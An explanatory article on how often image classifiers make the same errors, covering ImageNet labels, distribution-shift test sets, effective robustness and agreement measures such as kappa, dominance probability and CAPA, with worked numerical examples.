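# Diversity of errors among image classifiers: images that only a few models get right, and what they show about shared failures

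## What counts as an error, and why does it matter whether models share them?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Its accuracy is the share of test pictures for which that name matches the one recorded in the dataset. Two classifiers that are each right on eight of ten images both have 80% accuracy, even if they make different errors. They may both miss the same two images. Or they may miss four different images between them, in which case at least one classifier is right on every image.

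The difference matters to anyone who combines models or uses one to check another. If the two classifiers miss different images, they disagree on all four of those images, and the disagreement is a reason to send them to a person or a third model. If they miss the same images and give them the same wrong names, they agree on all ten images, and comparing them doesn't reveal the errors.

Studies outside computer vision suggest how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen language models answered legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure slightly overstates the group's ability, since one of fifteen models will sometimes pick the right option by luck. Models that failed on a question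 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so asking all three models adds little to asking one. For infectious-disease forecasts, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports a 34% improvement from an ensemble that averages several models' forecasts. The improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

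### ImageNet and its labels

Most of the evidence on shared errors in vision comes from ImageNet-1k, the dataset behind a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, fifty for each class. The organisers did not release the labels for the test images, so researchers mostly report results on the validation images. Some classes are more specific than others, and 120 of them are breeds of dog. Mistaking one terrier breed for another counts as one error, the same as mistaking a terrier for a truck.

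Every image has one label. The organisers searched for each class name on image search engines and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, to vote on whether each result showed the class. The workers did not have to list what else was in the picture. A photograph of a desk can be labelled "computer keyboard" and also show a mouse, which is another of the 1,000 classes, but the answer "mouse" counts as an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five annotation errors, but this kind of check tests whether the labelled object is present, so it would not flag the desk photograph.

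An error here means that a model's answer differs from the recorded label, and some of these mismatches occur because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on a collection of difficult images drawn partly from ImageNet. Among the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of each model's errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

A classifier gives each of the 1,000 classes a score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the labelled class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. From here on, "accuracy" means top-1 accuracy unless stated otherwise. A model with an accuracy of 76% misses 12,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Two such models could miss the same 12,000 images, or as many as 24,000 between them.

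### Pre-training, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Engineers usually make an ImageNet classifier by starting a neural network from random weights and training it on the 1.28 million labelled images. They can also pre-train the network on another, usually larger, collection and then continue training it on ImageNet, a step called fine-tuning. For this step, they typically replace the network's last layer, which turns its internal description of an image into class scores, with a new one that has 1,000 outputs. They then train either that layer alone or the whole network. Several of the models in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) were pre-trained on JFT, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

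A zero-shot classifier gets no labelled examples from the dataset. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs, and it moves the vectors of an image and its own text closer together and those of mismatched images and texts further apart.

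To classify ImageNet images with CLIP, one writes a phrase for each class using the pattern "A photo of a {label}.", computes the 1,000 text vectors, and assigns each image to the class whose vector is closest to its own. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the full ImageNet training set. Using the phrase pattern instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. A bare name can be ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. Some of a zero-shot model's errors therefore depend on how the class descriptions are worded, which is not a source of error for an ordinary classifier.

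CLIP had surely seen many pictures of dogs among its 400 million training pairs. It was "zero-shot" on ImageNet because it had not been trained on ImageNet's particular selection of pictures and the labels ImageNet gives them. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's training pictures and labels to fit a simple linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors, accuracy rose to 85.4%.

### Test sets that differ from ImageNet

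ImageNet's validation images come from the same collection effort as its training images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a model (in-distribution) and the data on which it has to perform (out-of-distribution). Studies of shared errors repeatedly use three test sets for ImageNet models, and the severity of the shift differs a lot among them.

The mildest of these test sets is ImageNetV2. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, with Flickr photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to Mechanical Turk workers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, while chance accounts for only about one point in either direction with that many images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly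 harder images and found little evidence that years of tuning on the old validation set had caused it.

For *ObjectNet*, a harder test, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and camera angle chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, they report a 40–45% drop in performance for models trained on ImageNet. People can easily recognize a chair lying on its side on a bed, for example, but such images are rare in ImageNet.

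The third set, ImageNet-R, comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which ImageNet's annotators were instructed to exclude. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

All three are natural shifts as Taori, Dave and colleagues define them in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), meaning that the images are unaltered. In a synthetic shift, researchers alter existing images, for instance by adding noise or blur. Taori and colleagues found that gains on synthetic shifts seldom carried over to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree in the case of ImageNet-R, where training on artificially distorted images cut the ResNet-50's error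 rate to 53.2%.

### The linear trend and effective robustness

These losses are large but surprisingly regular. Recht and colleagues evaluated a testbed (a fixed collection of trained models run on the same images) and plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original validation set. The points lay close to a straight line, and the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network, came 64th on both. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later rescaled the accuracies of 219 ImageNet models and fitted a line with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every point sits exactly on the line. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of ten classes, longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the same line.

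The trend was observed on particular pairs of test sets and does not always hold. Miller and colleagues also trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples, then tested them on samples from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question, to 95% on the new one. Where the trend does hold, Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute it in part to the similarity of the models' errors.

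A reliable line makes it possible to separate two reasons for doing well on shifted data. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is ahead on the shifted data, but it started ten points higher and lost far more. Their remedy is to compare each model with what the trend predicts for a model of its original accuracy. If β stands for that prediction, then

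effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on original data).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues published the fit

logit(new accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(original accuracy) − 0.4896,

where logit(a) is the natural logarithm of a/(1 − a). Take a model that is right on 76% of the original images. The ratio 0.76/0.24 is 3.167, and its logarithm is 1.153. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 leaves 0.574. To turn this back into an accuracy, raise e to the power 0.574, which gives 1.775, and divide by one more than that: 1.775/2.775 is 0.64. The predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 64%, so a model that in fact reaches 67% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

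The same arithmetic works for real models. In the table below, the first three models' accuracies come from Recht and colleagues, and CLIP's come from Radford and colleagues. The last two columns follow from the fit. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted for ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.8 | +0.2 |
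| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 | −0.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.2 | +5.9 |
| CLIP with a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 | +0.1 |

The three ordinary networks are within a third of a point of the line, well inside the sampling error of about one point, and zero-shot CLIP is far above it. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet's training images removed almost all of CLIP's advantage on this test set, even though accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by nearly six points. Effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data can therefore move in opposite directions. On ImageNet-R, the fitted version's accuracy was lower, at 84.2% against 88.9%.

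Small values of effective robustness also depend on the shape of the fit. Recht and colleagues first described the ImageNetV2 trend without rescaling, as 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. That line fits well in the middle of the range and badly at the ends. For a method from before the neural-network era with an original accuracy of 35.1%, it predicts 18.8%, while the logit fit predicts 25.8% and the measured value was 24.1%. At the upper end, the fitted CLIP classifier would have 1.3 points of effective robustness under the linear fit instead of 0.1. A difference of about a point between two models means little unless both figures come from the same fit and the same testbed.

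Effective robustness is computed from totals, but it sets a minimum on how far two models' errors differ. Suppose two models both score 76% on ImageNet, and one gets 6,400 of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images right while the other gets 6,700. The second must be right on at least 300 images that the first misses. The real number may be much higher, because the first model can also be right on many images that the second misses, and these cancel in the totals. Two models that both lie exactly on the line may fail on the same images or on largely different ones, like the two classifiers with their ten images.

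## How is the overlap between two models' errors measured?

Accuracy totals don't distinguish these cases, so the models have to be compared image by image. Suppose model A is right on 76% of a test set and model B on 80%. Each image falls into one of four cells, depending on whether A, B, both or neither gets it right. The figures below are invented but realistic for ordinary ImageNet models.

| % of images | B right | B wrong | Total |
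|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 71 | 5 | 76 |
| A wrong | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With the two accuracies fixed, the table has only one free number. If A misses 24% of the images, B misses 20%, and both miss 15%, then A alone misses 9%, B alone misses 5%, and both get the other 71% right. Any measure based on these right and wrong answers expresses that one number in some form. The choice of measure starts to matter in comparisons between pairs of models with different accuracies.

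The usual baseline is independence, which means that knowing A missed an image doesn't help predict whether B missed it. If their errors were independent, multiplying the accuracies would give the share of images both get right, 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, and multiplying the error rates would give the share both miss, 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%. A and B actually both miss 15%, about three times as many.

### Four measures from the same table

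Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, define the similarity of two models as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. For A and B, this is 71% + 15% = 86%. If their errors were independent, it would be 60.8% + 4.8% = 65.6%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the same quantity the observed error overlap. The name is slightly misleading, because most of the 86% is images that both models got right.

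The remaining 14% is the error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. It would be 34.4% if the models' errors were independent. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) chose this measure in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* because they wanted to combine models, and on these images the combined answer depends on which model is more confident.

Mania and Sra explain the linear trend using dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate model (A) gets right and the more accurate one (B) gets wrong. It leaves out the images that only B gets right. Here it is 5%, whereas it would be 0.76 × 0.20 = 15.2% if the models' errors were independent. It is also the most that A could add to B's accuracy. Someone who always knew which model to trust would be right on 85% of the images, five points more than B alone. If the dominance probability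 is zero, B is right on every image that A gets right.

A simple identity connects these measures. B's lead of four points is the difference between the 9% that only B gets right and the 5% that only A gets right. The 9% therefore equals the gap plus the dominance probability, and the two cells together equal the gap plus twice the dominance probability. Subtracting them from the whole gives

similarity = 1 − accuracy gap − 2 × dominance probability,

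or 1 − 0.04 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.86. Some disagreement is unavoidable when one model is better than the other. Beyond that, every image that only the weaker model gets right has a counterpart that only the stronger one gets right, which is why the dominance probability counts twice.

The fourth measure, error consistency, is a version of kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for agreement between two human raters. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each answer is right or wrong:

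kappa = (observed similarity − expected similarity) / (1 − expected similarity).

Expected similarity is the agreement two models would have if their errors were independent. For A and B, kappa is (0.86 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.204/0.344, or about 0.59. The models could exceed chance agreement by at most 34.4 percentage points, and they exceed it by 20.4. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce. Geirhos and colleagues treat a high kappa as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that networks and people recognise objects in the same way, since two different methods can fail on the same inputs.

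### How accuracy affects each measure

The next table applies the four measures to A and B and to three hypothetical pairs. The last row uses the accuracies of AlexNet and PNASNet-5 Large, in the hypothetical case where PNASNet is right on every image that AlexNet gets right.

| Pair of models | Similarity | Error inconsistency | Dominance probability | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (76% and 80%) | 86% | 14% | 5% | 0.59 |
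| Same accuracies, independent errors | 65.6% | 34.4% | 15.2% | 0 |
| Both 92.5%, independent errors | 86% | 14% | 7% | 0 |
| 56.5% and 82.9%, second dominates first | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0% | 0.42 |

The first and third rows have the same similarity, although the errors of A and B overlap strongly and those of the 92.5% models overlap only by chance. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Error inconsistency is one minus similarity, so it has the same weakness. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem by mostly comparing models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. Mania and Sra's models ranged in accuracy from 21% to 83%, so they could not do this and used dominance probability instead.

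Dominance probability also depends on accuracy, because it cannot exceed the error rate of the stronger model. Unlike the other measures, it shows how often the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong. In the last row, this never happens, even though the models disagree on more than a quarter of the images.

Kappa distinguishes the first row from the third, but it also depends on the models' accuracies. Two models with different accuracies can't be right on exactly the same images, so their kappa can't reach 1. For A and B, kappa could range from −0.28, if they never missed the same image, to 0.88, if B got every image right that A did. For the pair in the last row, the observed 0.42 is the maximum their accuracies allow. If only one model makes errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, the formula divides by zero. A low kappa between a weak model and a strong one may therefore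 reflect only the difference in their accuracies.

### Kappa as copying, and its margin of error

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. They imagine two equally accurate classifiers. On each image, the second copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with probability p, and otherwise is right or wrong at random, at its usual rate. The two agree on every copied image and, by chance, on some of the others, so their similarity is p + (1 − p) × expected similarity. Substituting this into the formula for kappa shows that kappa equals p. A kappa of 0.6 between equally accurate models is therefore the value we would expect if one model copied 60% of its results from the other.

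With unequal accuracies a correction factor appears. If a is the accuracy of the model that is the source of the copies, then

kappa = p × [1 − a² − (1 − a)²] / (1 − expected similarity).

If A is the source, the factor is 0.3648/0.344 = 1.06, and p is 0.56. If B is the source, the factor is 0.32/0.344 = 0.93, and p is 0.64. So the same table fits either B copying 56% of A's results or A copying 64% of B's. The factor is 1 only when the source is right half the time.

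Although it isn't meant literally, the copying model is useful because it can generate artificial results with any chosen kappa. These results show how far an estimate strays from the true value when the test is small. For existing results, Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the tested images, allowing repeats, and recompute kappa each time. The middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. With a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide, and it widens when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. They recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%.

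Such an interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of images. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images it would be about 0.02 wide, so sampling error hardly matters when comparing two models on the full set. It is a much bigger problem in experiments with people, who rarely classify more than a few hundred images under each condition.

Klein and colleagues re-analysed Model-VS-Human, a benchmark that ranks 52 vision models by their average kappa with human observers on distorted images. They found that every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models other than the leader could have been second. They estimated the Brain-Score intervals with the copying model because the image-by-image results were not available. They conclude that many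 published differences between vision models are not statistically significant, although people agree with one another more than the models agree with people.

These differences are in how closely models match humans, not in how closely they match each other. Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a demanding test, because all the models saw the same images and an unusual batch would move their scores together. When Klein and colleagues resampled the Model-VS-Human data, the average rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.88, which means about 94% of model pairs kept their order. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, although we can't tell from it which of two neighbouring models is ahead.

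### Shared difficulty

Kappa corrects for the models' accuracy but treats all images as equally difficult. If some images are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, errors will concentrate on the hard ones, and kappa will be positive even if the models have nothing else in common.

The table for A and B can arise in this way. Take 100 images, including 68 easy ones that both models always get right. Of the 32 hard ones, A gets 8 right and B gets 12, independently of each other. On average, both models then get 32 × 8/32 × 12/32 = 3 of the hard images right by chance. That leaves 5 that only A gets right, 9 that only B gets right, and 15 that both miss. Adding the 68 easy images to the 3 gives 71 that both get right, so every cell matches the original table. Kappa is 0.59 over all 100 images and exactly 0 over the 32 hard ones.

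*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes the role of difficulty explicit by rewriting the formula as

kappa = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected similarity),

where covariance measures how far two sets of results rise and fall together from image to image. The paper compares a model's results with the share of people who got each item right, and so describes kappa as a measure of whether the two find the same items difficult. The algebra is the same for two models. The covariance of A and B is 0.71 − 0.608 = 0.102, and twice that is the 0.204 in the earlier calculation.

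One way to control for difficulty is to remove the easiest and hardest images. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) deleted the ImageNet images that all, or nearly all, of their models got right or got wrong. Kappa on the remaining images was lower, in many cases almost zero. They take this as evidence that the deleted images caused most of the agreement, and point out that any two models could still have agreed on the rest. But the deletion itself lowers kappa, because it removes agreements and hardly any disagreements. If the testbed contained only A and B, deletion would leave just the 14 images on which they differ, and kappa would be −0.85. The effect is weaker with a dozen models, but it may still account for some of the fall.

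Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimate difficulty instead of deleting images. They borrow item response theory from educational testing, which in its simplest form sets

probability that model j gets item i right = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Once θⱼ, dᵢ and aᵢ are fitted, the next step is to subtract the predicted probabilities from the actual results and check whether the differences still correlate between two models. On multiple-choice answers from two collections of language models, one of 72 and one of 451, allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

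Errors that look uncorrelated after accounting for item difficulty don't show that the models fail independently, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. Jo and colleagues show this with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them are random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors looked uncorrelated, because the estimates attributed every shared error to a hard item. When they added other kinds of models, which got some of those items right, the correlation appeared. They also prove that a detailed enough description of the items can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers as independent errors.

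So we cannot tell from the results alone whether two models share a weakness or merely face the same hard images. The analyst has to decide how much agreement to expect. The distinction matters little in practice to someone combining A and B, since both miss the same 15% of images either way, but it matters for the claim that two networks have learned the same thing.

### When both models are wrong

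All four measures depend only on whether each answer is right. If A and B give the same wrong label to every image in the 15% that both miss, their answers differ on 14% of all images, but if they give different wrong labels to each of those images, their answers differ on 29%. Similarity is 86% and kappa is 0.59 in both cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that separates them, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa:

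CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The ingredients are different. For each image, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to a class, and adds up these products over all classes. Observed agreement is the average of that sum over the images. It is how often the models would give the same answer if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is

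m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (C − 1),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct class, and C is the number of classes. The second term assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes.

If only the final answers are available, each model's chosen class is given probability 1. Observed agreement is then the share of images on which the two models give the same answer, and m₁ and m₂ are their accuracies. With 1,000 classes, expected agreement for A and B is 0.608 + 0.048/999, which rounds to 0.608. If A and B always give the same wrong answer on the 15% of images they both get wrong, observed agreement is 0.86 and CAPA is 0.64. If they always give different wrong answers on those images, observed agreement is 0.71 and CAPA is 0.26. With two classes, only one wrong answer is possible for each image, so CAPA computed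 from final answers equals kappa.

Using the probabilities adds information about confidence. If one model gives two classes 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers although their predictions barely differ. Two models can also choose the same answer with very different confidence, such as 99% and 51%. A model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is completely certain of every answer.

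CAPA's assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes fits ImageNet poorly. A model that misclassifies a terrier is far more likely to predict another terrier breed than a truck, so two models will sometimes pick the same wrong breed without sharing any particular fault. CAPA counts this as agreement beyond chance, much as kappa counts agreement that arises because some images are hard for both models.

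### From pairs to a whole testbed

A simple summary for more than two models is the number of them that get each image right. Meding and colleagues plot these counts and compare them with the binomial distribution, which independent models would produce if all images were equally difficult. With 13 such models, each right 69% of the time, most images would have about nine correct answers. All 13 models would be right on 0.8% of the images and all 13 wrong on fewer than one in a million. If the models shared every error, all 13 would be right on 69% of the images and all 13 wrong on the other 31%. The counts for real ImageNet models are much closer to this two-group split than to the binomial distribution.

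The counts can rule out explanations that fit every pair of models. The split into 68 easy and 32 hard images reproduces the table for A and B exactly. But if 66 models like A were each right on a random quarter of the hard images, the share of images they all missed would be 0.32 × 0.75⁶⁶, or about two in a billion. Mania and colleagues found that 66 real ImageNet models all missed 4.7%. Some images must be much harder than the other hard ones, or have labels that no good model would match.

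An image is unsolved if every model in a testbed gets it wrong. One measure of shared failure is the share of the test set that is unsolved. Another is the share of unsolved images that a new model gets right, such as the 10% that Andreassen and colleagues report. Both measures depend on which models are in the testbed.

A new model, N, is tested on the same 100 images. It is right on 6 of the 15 images that A and B both miss, and on 7 of the 9 that only B gets right. Two other models, C and D, are available for the testbed. C gets 5 of the 15 right, and N is also right on 4 of those. D gets 5 others right, and N is wrong on all of them.

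| Testbed | Unsolved images | N is right on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| A, B | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| A, B and a duplicate of B | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| A, B, D | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 2 | 40% |

N gives the same answers in every row, but its share ranges from 20% to 60%. Adding a model to the testbed can never increase the number of unsolved images, but it can raise or lower N's share of them. The share falls when the added model solves mostly images that N also solves, and rises when it solves mostly others. Adding near-duplicates of existing models enlarges the testbed but leaves the set of unsolved images almost unchanged. A claim that a model solves a tenth of the images that "all" others miss therefore needs a list of those other models.

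The number of unsolved images a new model gets right also needs to be compared with the number for ordinary models, because almost any new model will get a few right, some by luck. The models already in the testbed can't be used directly, since an unsolved image is one that all of them miss. Researchers can instead remove one model, find the images that all the remaining models miss, and count how many of these the removed model gets right. Andreassen and colleagues made this leave-one-out comparison for models in their testbed.

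In the example, C is right on 5 of the 15 images that A and B leave unsolved, or 33%, and N is right on 40% of them. Against the full testbed of A, B and C, N scores only 20%, so comparing that figure with C's leave-one-out share of 33% makes C look like the more unusual model. The size of this distortion depends on how many images only the removed model solved. If the full testbed has U unsolved images and the removed model is the only one to get x others right, its leave-one-out share is x/(U + x), here 5/(10 + 5). When x is small compared with U, removing the model barely changes the set of unsolved images, so its share can be compared fairly with a newcomer's.

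## How similar are the errors of ordinary ImageNet models?

Mania and colleagues measured the overlap among standard models by comparing every pair of the 66 classifiers that Recht and colleagues had gathered for ImageNetV2, 2,145 pairs in all. The classifiers include AlexNet and the later ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and Inception networks, and their average accuracy is 75.6%. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% for models with the same accuracies and independent errors. The observed agreement is 23 points above chance, out of a possible 38, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. The invented models A and B have almost the same kappa.

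Mania and Sra measured the dominance probability for each pair of the same 66 models, which is the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them, so the stronger model also got right most of the images that the weaker one did. If two models of average accuracy made independent errors, the probability would be 0.756 × 0.244, or about 18%.

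Dominance probability also fell as the gap in accuracy grew, which Mania and Sra interpret as a sign that better models dominate weaker ones more completely. Part of the fall, however, occurs because a more accurate model misses fewer images. If AlexNet (56.5%) and PNASNet-5 Large (82.9%) made independent errors, their dominance probability would be 0.565 × 0.171 = 9.7%, about half the figure for two average models with independent errors. A dominance probability of 4% is therefore stronger evidence of shared errors in an evenly matched pair than in an uneven one.

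Mania and colleagues made their count to explain why ImageNet's validation set had stayed useful after years of repeated testing. When researchers test many models on the same images, some will score well by luck. A standard calculation that ignores similarity between models allows 257,397 models of average accuracy before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the measured similarity raises this number about fourfold. If two models are right on the same images, their scores are off by the same amount, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. Similarity was also high on CIFAR-10 among models from automated searches over training settings and network designs.

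### Networks compared with people

Comparing networks with people helps show whether a kappa of 0.6 is high. Geirhos and colleagues had ten volunteers and sixteen convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small learned filters) sort the same altered pictures into 16 broad categories, such as car, dog and chair. The volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 "cue conflict" images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

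On all three kinds of picture, the average kappa between two networks was higher than between two people, although the people were more accurate. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%. Networks of the same family agreed slightly more than networks of different families, but the highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. That ranking means little, because this pair was the highest of 120, and with only 160 pictures, sampling error can move a kappa of this size by about 0.1 in either direction.

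The cue conflict images give more reliable figures because there are more of them. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with CORnet-S, a network whose designers imitated the feedback connections in the primate visual system. This design made almost no difference to which images the network missed. Kappa was 0.711 between the two networks, compared with 0.331 between two people and about 0.07 between a person and either network.

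Some of the difference between 0.711 and 0.331 comes from people's random lapses of attention, which lower the kappa between two people even if they recognise objects in the same way. A trained network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture. The sixteen networks also learned from the same 1.28 million images, whereas no two people have seen the same things.

The gap between people and networks remained in a later re-analysis by Klein and colleagues, although they note that accuracies differ more between a person and a model than between two people, which lowers the kappa for person-model pairs. The model closest to people was a version of CLIP that used a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

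*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same human data and groups 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much each reduced people's accuracy, to compare models on pictures that people find equally hard. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently similar to people, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on a newer set of distorted images, designed for models trained on web-scale data. These are well above the 0.07 from 2020, but both the pictures and the models are different, so the increase isn't a direct measure of progress.

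### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues argue that networks agree mainly because some images are easy and others hard for any network. They chose eleven very different models, including vision transformers, networks with feedback connections and networks trained partly without labels, and counted how many got each validation image right. They call an image "trivial" if at most one model misses it and "impossible" if at most one gets it right.

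The table sets their result beside two imaginary collections of models with 70% accuracy.

| Eleven models | Trivial (10 or 11 right) | In between (2 to 9 right) | Impossible (0 or 1 right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by Meding and colleagues | 46.0% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Independent errors | 11.3% | 88.7% | 0.005% |
| Identical errors | 70% | 0% | 30% |

If eleven models made their errors independently, two or three of 50,000 images would be impossible. For the real models, about 5,750 were. Higher accuracy would not close the gap, because with eleven independent models at 80% accuracy, only 32% of the images would be trivial and practically none would be impossible.

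An image that is impossible in this sense is not necessarily unsolved, since a single model may get it right. Some of the impossible images have wrong labels, but Meding and colleagues found that label errors don't account for all of them.

They also trained thirteen versions of one network, ResNet-18, with different settings. For these, 48.2% of the images were trivial, 14.3% impossible and 37.5% in between. The middle group was only about five percentage points larger for the eleven very different designs. The comparison is rough because the number of models differs, but it suggests that a network's design has little influence on which images are easy or hard for it.

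### Does removing the extremes show what causes the agreement?

Meding and colleagues also blame the images because many kappas fell towards zero once the trivial and impossible ones were gone. But the removal itself lowers kappa, even when no image is harder than another. Take three models that toss a coin for every image. There are eight equally likely combinations of right and wrong answers, and two of them are unanimous. In each of the other six, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. After the unanimous images are gone, every pair agrees on a third of the rest, where chance predicts a half, and

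kappa = (1/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = −1/3.

Before the removal it was 0.

With eleven coin-tossing models, the effect almost disappears, and kappa is about −0.01 after the removal. This is because only 24 of the 2,048 possible combinations have at most one dissenter, so the removal affects just 1.2% of the images, whereas Meding and colleagues removed 57.5%.

Their reply, that any two models could still have agreed on the remaining images, is correct for a single pair. Two models can be right and wrong on exactly the same images while the other nine disagree enough to keep every image in the middle group.

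But it can't be true of all 55 pairs at once. If nine models get an image right and two get it wrong, both models are right in 36 pairs and both are wrong in one, so 37 of the 55 pairs agree, or 67%. No image in the middle group has more agreement than this, and an image with a six-to-five split has only 45%. If the models are equally accurate on the remaining images, their average kappa there cannot exceed 0.35, however similar they are.

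In practice, the average kappa will usually be much lower on the middle group than on the full set. Suppose that the eleven models are equally accurate and unanimous on every trivial and impossible image, and that the other images are spread evenly by the number of models that get them right, from two to nine. The average kappa is then 0.56 on the full set and 0.09 on the middle group. Both figures follow from the counts alone, so they would be the same whether the impossible images were hard for any conceivable classifier or all eleven networks had picked up one shared fault in training.

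The fall in kappa therefore can't show whether the images or the models are responsible. Removing the trivial and impossible images is more useful for comparing pairs of models. These images raise every pair's kappa, so without them it is easier to see that some pairs are more alike than others, as Meding and colleagues also report.

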